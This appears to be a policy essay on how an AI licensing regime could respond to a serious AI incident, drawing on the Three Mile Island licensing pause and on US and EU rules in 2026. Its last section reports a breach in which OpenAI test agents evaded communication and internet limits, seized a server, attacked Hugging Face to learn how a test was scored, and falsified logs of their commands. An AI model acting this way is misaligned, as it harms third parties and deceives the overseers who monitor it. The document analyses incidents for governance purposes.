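# How an AI Licensing Regime Might Respond to a First Serious AI Incident

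## Licensing, serious incidents and the four possible responses

A licensing regime makes an activity or product unlawful until an authority approves it. Governments license nuclear power stations, airliners and medicines. Since 2023 some policymakers and companies have proposed the same treatment for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI advocated licensing them in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Political opinion has since turned against licensing, and no American statute requires a licence for a frontier model today.

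Licensed industries have had serious accidents despite licensing. Regulators then had to decide what to do about the next application, the feature that had proved dangerous, and everything already in operation. An AI regulator would face the same decisions, and its choices would depend heavily on its powers at the time and the type of incident.

### What a licence adds

Reporting duties and liability rules are lighter tools than a licence. Under a reporting duty, a company tells the authority what has gone wrong and may carry on selling. Under a liability rule, injured people can sue afterwards, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to be careful. How well liability works depends on what law a court can find to apply. OpenAI faces a class action over the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the plaintiffs argue that the autonomous nature of the incident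 is no defence, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", because it is unclear which laws cover harm by chatbots.

An applicant for a licence has to show that the product meets a standard before anyone uses it. The authority can attach conditions to its approval, for example that the developer offer a model only to vetted customers, and inspectors can check that the developer keeps to them. If the developer breaks a condition, or an accident shows that the approval was a mistake, the authority can suspend the licence, which takes that one model out of service, or revoke it. When an accident happens, the authority therefore already has a file on the product, staff who know it and a legal power to stop its use. A government without a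 licensing regime has to look for a suitable power in its other laws.

Careless or partisan officials can do harm with the same powers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, distinguishes a governance process from official discretion by its published thresholds, fixed time limits and right of appeal. Under De Mooy's plan, a review would have one of five outcomes: the model could proceed, proceed with conditions, go to a limited group, wait a bounded time for more evidence, or face restriction under a named legal authority. Officials would give written reasons for each decision, and if they missed the deadline, the model would be released by default. De Mooy intended these outcomes for review before release, but a regulator could also use them when reopening an approval after an incident. Release by default is harder to defend at that point, since the model has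 already done damage.

### Three kinds of serious incident

A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or comes close to causing, death, major damage, a severe security breach or loss of its developer's control. American state bills on frontier models set a much higher bar for "catastrophic risk", roughly 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the European Union also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm, according to CSIS. A regulator that waited for harm on the American scale would have few smaller events to learn from first.

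Incidents come in three kinds. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to do harm, such as when a criminal uses one to break into a hospital's network. A malfunction is a model's failure at legitimate work, such as when a coding agent deletes the records it was supposed to tidy. Loss of control occurs when a system acts outside its developer's intentions and the developer does not notice or cannot promptly stop it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

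Keeping the two apart matters in practice because a developer can lose control of a model that no customer has ever used. In October 2026, a new federal task force on AI took up its first case, which involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A licence that governed only the release of models might never have applied to that model.

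The kind of incident affects which response fits:

- After misuse, the model may have worked exactly as its developer built it. The remedy lies in who can reach the dangerous ability and what the model refuses to do, along with the prosecution of the culprit. Stopping every developer's next release does little about an ability that criminals already have.
- A malfunction often sits in one product, much as a faulty part sits in one type of aircraft. The authority can suspend that product, have the developer repair it, and look for the same fault elsewhere.
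- Loss of control makes the best case for a wider stop. The cause may lie in a training method that several developers share, and for some weeks nobody may know which other models have the fault. Rules written in response also have to reach testing and use inside the company.

Actual incidents will be harder to classify. When an attacker gets past a model's safeguards through a loophole, a malfunction has made the misuse possible, and early reports may not establish which mattered more. A regulator that has to act in the first week is therefore partly guessing at the kind of incident, so it has reason to choose measures that are easy to change.

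### The four responses

A **pause** is a time-limited stop on new approvals, releases or training runs that applies to several or all developers. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing new reactor licences while it worked out what to change. Unlike a suspension, a pause holds back future products, most of which have no known fault.

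A **capability-specific rule** applies only to models with a particular dangerous ability. For example, a government could require that any model able to find and exploit software flaws above a set level be released only to vetted security teams for its first months. Such abilities are hard to measure, and lawmakers have often used training compute as a stand-in, with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations in several American proposals and 10²⁵ in the EU. De Mooy points out that cheap adjustments after training can change a model's abilities without moving it across either threshold.

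A **backfit** is a new safety requirement imposed on something already licensed or in use. After the hijackings of September 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration made airlines fit reinforced cockpit doors to aircraft already in service. An AI backfit might require developers to add a safeguard to models already in use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can make the change for every user at once, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public.

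**Self-policing** means that companies in an industry set standards for one another, inspect one another and punish violations. American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island, and its inspectors visit members' plants. The nearest AI counterpart is a looser accord that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI) signed at the White House in September 2026. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they have since agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The signatories have not agreed to inspect one another or to punish those that fall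 short, as self-policing would require.

Reforms after real accidents mix these responses, because each covers something the others miss. A backfit applies to models already in use, which a pause does not affect, but not to the next generation. The Three Mile Island accident led to a pause, backfits and an institute set up by the utilities. A regulator may also use the responses in sequence, pausing new approvals while it writes a rule for the dangerous ability and lifting the pause when the rule takes effect. The rule then supplies the restart criteria, which are the conditions set in advance for ending a pause or suspension.

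### Overreaction and paralysis

After an accident, critics accuse the authorities of doing too much or too little, and often of both. These charges are of little use unless evidence could disprove them, so "too much" and "too little" need definitions.

A measure is an overreaction if it costs more than the harm it prevents or continues after the reason for it has ended. It fails the first test if its cost is greater than (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H*, where *H* is the damage another incident would do, *p*₀ is the chance of one without the measure and *p*₁ is the chance with it. If another incident would do $10 billion of damage and a measure lowers the chance of one over the next year from 3% to 1%, the measure prevents $200 million of expected harm. An audit requirement that achieved this for $50 million would pass the first test, but a pause that cost developers and their customers $1 billion would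 be an overreaction.

In practice both probabilities are guesses, especially after a first accident, when there is no record to base them on. The fair procedure is to try a range of values and call a measure an overreaction only if it fails across most of that range. The other half of the definition is easier to check because it requires only the stated reason for the measure and the date that reason stopped applying. This check is impossible if the regulator states no reason and no restart criteria, which is one good argument for requiring both. A sunset clause, under which a law or order lapses on a set date unless someone renews it, also forces a review of whether the reason still applies.

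Paralysis is the failure to adopt a known, affordable fix. A fix is known if somebody has described it well enough for others to carry it out, and affordable if it passes the cost test above. The absence of a new law does not prove paralysis, because it is reasonable to wait if investigators do not yet understand what happened. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. That would count as paralysis inside a company if the staff had a workable remedy to offer, and otherwise as a missed warning.

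An authority can commit both failures after a single accident. It might hold up every new model for a year while not requiring a simple safeguard in models already in use.

### The law in December 2026

The central document in the United States is *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with a striking ability to find flaws in software. The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a "voluntary framework", developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing,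 preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The order's 30-day period runs only until a model's release to trusted partners, although press reports often described it as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* interprets the order as allowing a model to stay with those partners indefinitely. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but neither length settles what happens if officials and the developer still disagree at the end, a gap that the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) identifies. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Because the order's test concerns cyber abilities, a model would not come under it merely for malfunctioning in a hospital or a bank.

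The framework itself might answer some of this, but the government has kept it secret. Officials finished it in August, and CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government replied in a letter that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. Much of the industry knows as little as the public. Fortune (2026) reported in August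 that the thresholds, the models covered and the list of trusted partners were open questions, and that only a handful of companies had attended the briefing.

Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that developers wait for government consent before release although no statute requires it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, bases this argument on a sequence of events. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested it, and on 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, made the argument again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

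The government maintains that nothing is mandatory. Duball reports that Trump has called the September accord "morally binding", praised the companies' "self-policing" and opposed federal legislation. The federal task force that took up the visa case has told companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. But according to Stan, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

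The government is right as a matter of law. The order invokes no statute, and courts would quickly block a compulsory permit based on it, as Just Security notes. The critics' argument about incentives is persuasive, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its two best models will think hard before refusing a request. But the evidence for a standing system of consent is largely one delayed launch. "De facto licensing" describes the summer of 2026 well, but outsiders cannot establish whether it describes the rules that now apply as long as the seven pages remain secret.

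The European Union does not require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model either, but the AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, considerable power over the model after release. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 101, it can fine a noncompliant provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. CSIS found that they cover more models than any American state law, because the EU sets a lower size threshold and can designate smaller models individually.

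California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is a disclosure law. Developers of frontier models must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and whether they used outside auditors, though the law does not require them to use any. They do not need the state's approval to release a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

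If a serious incident happened this month, two authorities could stop a model against its developer's will. The European Commission could do so within the EU, through a procedure that starts with evidence about the model. The US Commerce Department could use export controls, which rest on statutes and carry civil and criminal penalties. These controls concern foreigners' access, but when the June directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models, the models went offline for Americans too. SB 53 gives California no comparable power, and Executive Order 14409 gives the federal government none. De Mooy mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, as a way to compel developers to hand over models for review. A licensing authority with powers to approve, inspect and revoke would need an act of Congress.

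## Three Mile Island and the licensing pause of 1979–80

In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already had the licensing powers that Congress would still need to grant an American AI authority. After the accident at Three Mile Island, it let no new reactor load fuel for about 11 months or run at full power for about 17. The agency's papers record how officials improvised this pause and are useful to anyone who might have to order one for AI models.

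### The accident and an earlier warning

Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had two reactors. Before dawn on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to let off pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They also misread a high water level in one part of the system as a sign that the whole system was too full, so they cut the emergency cooling, which had started automatically, to a trickle.

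About half the core melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped, according to the NRC's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*. Studies of the local population over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. The public could not have known this at the time, and for some days the regulator did not know it either. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel might explode, and the agency needed a weekend to establish that the vessel held too little oxygen for the hydrogen to explode. About 144,000 people left the area over five days.

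Much the same thing had already happened in Ohio on 24 September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling because the water level looked high. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and since the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, it suffered no damage. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could have uncovered the core, and he asked the company to send every customer new instructions. An internal disagreement stalled the proposal, and 13 months later the operators at Three Mile Island had still not received any. The NRC later admitted that malfunctions of this kind had occurred at several plants and that nobody had put the information together or passed it on.

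Under the definitions used for AI incidents, the accident was a malfunction that human error made much worse. More than a year earlier, someone had described the failure in writing and proposed new instructions for operators, which would have cost almost nothing compared with the loss of a reactor. The case therefore meets the test for paralysis, although the paralysis was mainly the manufacturer's.

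### Two inquiries

President Carter signed the order for an outside inquiry two weeks after the accident. In *Remarks Announcing Establishment of the President's Commission* (Carter, 1979), he named John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, as its chairman. The 12-member panel's own investigators took more than 150 formal depositions, and it reported at the end of October, after about six and a half months. Meanwhile, the NRC hired Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, to lead a second inquiry with a team of lawyers from his firm, outside consultants and agency employees. Rogovin reported in January 1980.

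Rogovin's report was at least as harsh as Kemeny's, even though Rogovin answered to the agency whose conduct he was examining and Kemeny answered to the president. Both inquiries traced the accident mainly to people and organisations. Poor training, a confusing control room and the neglect of earlier warnings had turned a fairly minor equipment failure into a serious accident. Regulators and manufacturers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe and had given little thought to small leaks that operators might misunderstand. Rogovin's team also calculated that much more of the core would have melted if the operators had taken another 30 to 60 minutes to shut off the leak.

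Both groups wanted to replace the five-member commission at the head of the NRC with a single administrator, because they thought nobody was really in charge under the existing arrangement. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* also called on the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", since compliance with government rules would not guarantee safety. Utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

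Carter responded on 7 December in his remarks on the *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Carter, 1979). He said he agreed fully with the panel's recommendations, but he declined the most important one by keeping the five commissioners. He proposed instead to strengthen the chairman, who would choose key staff and act for the whole agency in an emergency. He gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency responsibility for emergency planning outside the plants, told the NRC to post a resident inspector at every reactor site sooner, and asked utilities to simplify their control rooms. He also replaced Hendrie as chairman and promised a successor from outside the agency. The *Statement on the Designation of Albert Carnesale as Chairman* (Carter, 1980) announced his choice in July 1980, but Carnesale never took up the post. Most of the practical recommendations fared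 better than the attempt to redesign the agency, perhaps because they needed less from Congress.

The Kemeny panel could not agree on a halt to new approvals. One motion would have stopped new construction permits until the investigations were over and the president and Congress had had time to consider them. It needed seven votes and failed with six in favour, four against and two abstentions. Kemeny (1979) wrote in *Supplemental Views* that he had voted for it and very much regretted the result. By then the NRC had been holding back licences for months without any recommendation from the panel.

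### How the pause began

The agency's staff started the pause without a formal order. After the accident, they stopped issuing both the construction permits that utilities needed to build reactors and the operating licences they needed to run them. The staff described this "freeze" to the commissioners at a briefing on 21 May 1979, nearly two months after the accident, and estimated that they needed three months.

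The commissioners asked their lawyers how to formalise the freeze. Leonard Bickwit (1979), the NRC's general counsel, replied on 29 May in *Options for Placing Limitations on Reactor Licensing*. He saw one legal difficulty. Independent boards heard each application, and an NRC regulation required the staff to issue a permit within ten days of a board's favourable decision. This mattered little for operating licences, because the staff had other questions to settle afterwards and could take as long as they needed. For construction permits, however, the regulation gave the applicant a right to the permit within those ten days. Bickwit wrote that an internal memorandum would be quick and easy to change but could not take that right away.

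He therefore recommended that the commissioners both suspend the ten-day regulation immediately and publish a policy statement announcing the freeze. They had used a policy statement to stop licensing once before, in 1976, after a court ruling, and nobody had challenged them. According to an NRC notice, that earlier freeze covered full-power licences and construction permits but not fuel loading or low-power tests.

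Bickwit also considered how a freeze should end. A fixed date would let utilities plan, but the agency might not know how long it needed until its analysis of the accident was well advanced, and moving the date would hurt any utility that had relied on it. Alternatively, the commissioners could resume licensing once the staff had made certain findings, for instance about operator training or emergency plans. Everyone would then know what the agency cared about, but the agency would need these restart criteria before it understood the accident well enough to choose sensible ones.

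### From the vote to the first full-power licence

The informal freeze ran through the summer. On 4 October the commissioners voted 5–0 for an interim policy statement, and Samuel Chilk (1979) set down its terms in *Discussion of Procedures for Commission Review of License Applications*. The staff could issue no new licence unless the commissioners themselves acted, and the boards could make no decision authorising one. But the boards could keep deciding individual issues, and the staff could continue reviews and hearings wherever they felt ready, so that a backlog of unread applications would not prolong the delay. In November the commissioners also suspended the ten-day regulation, as Bickwit had advised.

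Carter endorsed the pause in his December statement but asked the NRC to finish within six months, or by 7 June 1980. Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran a month before the statement, and the president was worried about imported oil. He said one nuclear plant displaced 35,000 barrels a day. He could not impose his deadline because the NRC was an independent agency, as he acknowledged in the same speech.

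Licensing resumed in stages, starting in February 1980, when the commissioners ended the pause for fuel loading and low-power testing. By then the staff had drawn up requirements for nearly finished plants, based on the agency's Action Plan for reform after the accident. The NRC's *FY 80 Program Area Review* (1980) lists the first three reactors to receive fuel-loading licences as Sequoyah in March, and North Anna 2 and Salem 2 in April. These licences allowed tests at up to 5% of full power, a level at which a reactor produces little heat and mistakes are easier to contain. In August, North Anna 2 in Virginia received the first full-power licence since the accident.

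The staff had expected the freeze to last three months from May 1979, but it lasted about nine for low-power licenses and fifteen for full-power licenses, and it missed the president's deadline by two months. A regulator planning a pause should probably assume a similar overrun, since the staff made their estimate before they knew what the inquiries would find.

The delay was long, but it directly affected few plants, and the immediate losses fell on the owners of the handful of reactors that were ready to run. At the end of August 1979, 91 units had construction permits and 25 more were under review for permits, according to the NRC's *Brown Book Highlights* (1979). Most of the 91 were years from completion, and work on them continued. Bickwit had listed halting all construction as an option, as well as publicly warning utilities that they were building at their own risk, but the commissioners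 never ordered a general halt.

### The sister plants and Unit 1

The pause on new licences did not cover reactors already running, some of which had the same weaknesses as Unit 2, so the NRC dealt with those separately. In May 1979 it ordered the seven other operating Babcock & Wilcox reactors to stay shut, or to shut down, until their owners had made the backup water supply more reliable, added an automatic shutdown for the kind of fault that had started the accident, and trained operators to recognise a small leak. All seven had permission to restart by July.

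Unit 1 at Three Mile Island had the same basic design as Unit 2, but the accident at Unit 2 had not damaged it. Its owner had shut it down for refuelling before 28 March. In July 1979 the commissioners ordered it to stay shut, and in August they called a public hearing on whether it should run again. They did not authorise a restart until 1985.

Questions about the owner took up most of the six years before Unit 1 restarted. The hearing had to reopen after it emerged that operators had cheated in their licensing examinations. The operating company was convicted in 1984 over false records of leaks at Unit 2 before the accident. Local residents also argued that the NRC should consider the psychological harm of a restart, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1983.

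The NRC asked the sister plants for specific repairs, and those reactors were running again in about two months. When it had to decide whether a company deserved trust, it had no list of tasks that would settle the matter, and each discovery led to new questions. The six-year process had value because it uncovered real misconduct. But a suspension can last far longer than the technical problem when restart depends partly on the licensee's character.

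### The end of reactor orders

The NRC received no application for a construction permit after 1978, and according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, utilities eventually cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ever ordered. At first sight, these facts fit the common claim that Three Mile Island ended the building of reactors in the United States.

Orders for new reactors had collapsed well before the accident, however. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, and by the end of 1978 they had cancelled dozens of earlier orders. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than they had forecast. Interest rates were high, and the inflation-adjusted cost of building a reactor more than doubled between the plants completed in 1971 and those completed in 1978. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear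 Power in the USA* dates the last construction start before 2013 to 1977, and attributes the gap largely to cheaper gas and frequent construction delays. The association represents the industry and has a motive to play down the accident, but the order figures support it on this point.

The pause also did not stop the reactors that were already under way. In the nine years after it granted the first full-power licence following the pause, the NRC granted more than 40 others, covering close to a third of the commercial reactors that had gone into service in the United States by 2003.

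The accident still did lasting harm to the industry. Utilities had to alter half-built plants to meet the new requirements, which added to already rising costs. In one survey after the accident, opponents of new reactors outnumbered supporters for the first time, although most people did not want to close existing plants. New evacuation rules also gave state governments a way to obstruct plants. The NRC required an emergency plan for the area within ten miles of each plant but could not compel a state to take part in one. New York refused to cooperate over the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which received a low-power licence but never went into commercial service. Massachusetts refused over Seabrook, just across its border in New Hampshire. Seabrook's owners had applied for a construction permit in 1973 and received their operating licence in 1990.

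It seems most likely that utilities stopped ordering reactors for economic reasons and that the accident helped prevent a recovery. It is hard to say how much the accident contributed, because the Chernobyl explosion in 1986 turned opinion further against reactors before the market had recovered. The licensing pause itself explains very little, since utilities had stopped ordering before it began and did not resume after it ended.

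In May 2025, however, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order attributed the scarcity of new reactors since 1978 to the agency's caution and left out the earlier fall in demand. The owner of Unit 1, which closed for economic reasons in 2019, announced in 2024 that it would reopen the reactor to supply Microsoft with electricity.

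### Reactors and AI models

Some of this carries over to AI. A few companies designed nearly all American reactors, and a few build nearly all American frontier models, so a regulator can quickly find the people responsible. In both fields, a flaw can affect a family of products. The NRC could order the same changes at seven reactors because it knew who had designed them. An AI regulator could do the same for models that share a training method, if developers had disclosed which ones do.

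The staged restart resembles a staged release, in which a developer offers a model to a small group of vetted customers before everyone else, much as North Anna 2 ran at 5% power before 100%. The analogy is closest for misuse, because a smaller group of users includes fewer criminals. It is weaker for loss of control, because a reactor is less dangerous at low power, while a model has all of its abilities from the first day of internal testing.

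The most important difference is legal. A utility could not run a reactor without a licence, so the NRC's staff could begin a pause by not issuing licences. An American AI developer needs no such permission, so an informal freeze like the one that began in spring 1979 would depend on developers' cooperation, unless the government used another power, such as export controls.

Even with a licensing law, a pause would work differently for four reasons.

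A reactor stays in one place, and an inspector can confirm that it is off. A shutdown order like the one for Unit 1 would have no effect on the copies of an open-weight model, and people may have altered many of them.

Carter wanted a short pause because the country would burn more foreign oil while it lasted. No foreign reactor could take over an idle plant's customers in Virginia, but users of an AI model can switch to a foreign one the same day, and an American licensing pause would not bind the foreign developer. Some of the risk would then move abroad with the business, which weakens the case for a long national pause and strengthens the case for agreement among governments.

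A reactor took many years to build and had a licence to run for 40, so a delay of 17 months was costly but bearable. Developers of frontier models release new ones every few months. The Kemeny inquiry was quick for its time, but an AI developer might retire the model at fault before a similar inquiry reported. The reactors that waited in 1979 were also the same reactors when they got their licences, whereas if AI developers went on training during a pause on releases, they would finish it with stronger models than the ones the regulator had stopped, and might already be using them internally.

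Nuclear regulators had no agreed figure for the chance of a major accident. A government-commissioned study led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen concluded in 1975 that the risk was very small, but critics attacked its methods, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, part of Unit 2's core melted. NRC inspectors could still check physical systems and procedures, such as whether a panel showed the true position of a valve or whether operators had practised for a small leak. Tests of AI models are less settled, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A regulator that required proof of general safety before ending a pause might never be able to end it. It would do better to require specific repairs that an outsider can verify, as the NRC did for the sister plants.

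## Reporting and investigating the incident

The NRC could order specific repairs at the sister plants because it knew within weeks roughly how the accident had happened. After an AI incident, most of the evidence is on the developer's servers, and at first only the developer may be able to discover that anything has gone wrong. The developer has to notice the event, judge how serious it is, stop it and save the records, then notify the authorities and any victims. Somebody also has to investigate and publish the findings.

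OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, and the public record is detailed enough to trace the incident through each of these steps. The most damaging mistakes happened in the first two steps, weeks before the break-in.

### The warnings and the breach

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training and testing several research models as agents, which work through a task step by step using software tools. It intended most of them to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first message between agents dates from 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note on an internal server asking others for it. By 26 May agents were using the same server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then, but the leaders who later ran the security response did not know how much the agents were communicating.

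A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that agents were using the server to pass messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server. The next day, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the server and blocked the methods they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July.

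Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private data and source code. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the breach with its own models. On 19 July an alert about an attack inside OpenAI's network prompted an investigation, and investigators linked the breach to OpenAI's models the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

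That week, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that other companies wanted to know more. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August, 36 days after the disclosure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own report the same day.

OpenAI found several causes. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and agents that could not solve a task kept trying and turned to cheating. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the breach. Earlier training had rewarded some cheating. OpenAI had also run these tests without the safeguards it uses in its public products and without its monitor of the models' written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before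 the break-in.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had called the search for solutions online a primary driver of the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring system. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not remove that motive.

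### Judging how serious an event is

The staff who looked at the agents' activity on 27 June had much of the relevant evidence but misjudged it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules of this kind for deciding which incidents need international coordination. An assessor applies eight criteria in order to reach one of three results: escalate, alert (share information or offer help) or discard.

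The assessor first considers whether AI was a cause of the event and how confidently that can be established, then whether the event falls in a field the law excludes, such as military use. If the event fails either test, the assessment ends.

The next criterion contains the immediate triggers. An incident escalates at once, even if nobody has confirmed any harm, in any of these cases:

- a model has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
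- somebody or something has moved a model's trained parameters, or weights, out of the developer's hands;
- the developer has lost control of the model.

Gomez and colleagues took the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox.

Under the remaining criteria, the assessor groups the event with earlier ones that share its root cause, identifies the type of harm and rates its severity. Harm at level four ("severe") or five ("catastrophic") leads to escalation if containing it would require several countries to work together. The assessor also considers whether permanent damage in one country would affect others. A near miss produces an alert if it has exposed a weakness that other systems may share.

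In a trial on ten incidents, the framework escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. In one of the discarded cases, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not tell the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The case failed the first filter because AI had not caused the shooting, so a regulator interested in failures to report would need another way to identify such cases. The trial was small, and the people who designed the framework also ran it and made the judgement calls.

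The Hugging Face breach passes both filters and escalates at once for loss of control. Judged only by the harm done, it would probably have received no more than an alert. It is less clear when it would have escalated. By 27 June agents had evaded restrictions on communication and internet access, which looks like loss of control. But staff could still have ended the test at any time, so someone defending their decision could argue that they had not lost control. The trigger would work better if it were based on something staff can observe, such as a model reaching the internet without permission.

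OpenAI has changed its default in a similar direction. It now expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so this rule would have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in if OpenAI had ranked the alert among the most severe.

### Stopping the system and saving the evidence

Containing an incident can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its server in early July, it erased the agents' messages from the live system, though responders had kept a copy of the old storage. After 20 July it blocked ExploitGym, shut down the models involved and moved their weights to restricted storage. It found and shut down one more copy on 29 July, more than a week after disclosing the breach. An order to withdraw a model would therefore have to require a search for every copy, including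 those that researchers have made for their own use.

Keeping a model's weights is of limited use if investigators cannot run the model. METR could not query the model mainly responsible for the incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access, but repeating the test under controlled conditions might have shown what triggered the behaviour. A regulator could require the developer to keep one working copy on an isolated machine for investigators.

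The records also had weaknesses. The transcripts of the agents' work had no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. Most also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified the record of what a command had done. All the falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. However, agents had also gained administrator access to the system holding their messages before OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the collection in any important way but could not rule it out. Developers should keep the authoritative log somewhere the model cannot write to, just as an airliner has no means of editing its flight recorder.

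American agencies have since recommended something close to this, though compliance is voluntary. NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* page dates the new practices for incidents during training and testing to 16 October 2026. They include tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence, root-cause analysis and stronger controls before a system restarts, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

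### What developers must report, and by when

Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model that causes injury or death, and stolen or leaked model weights that lead to harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. Gomez and colleagues point out that only the last category requires no confirmed harm.

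New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, has a similar definition and a 72-hour deadline. It takes effect in January 2027.

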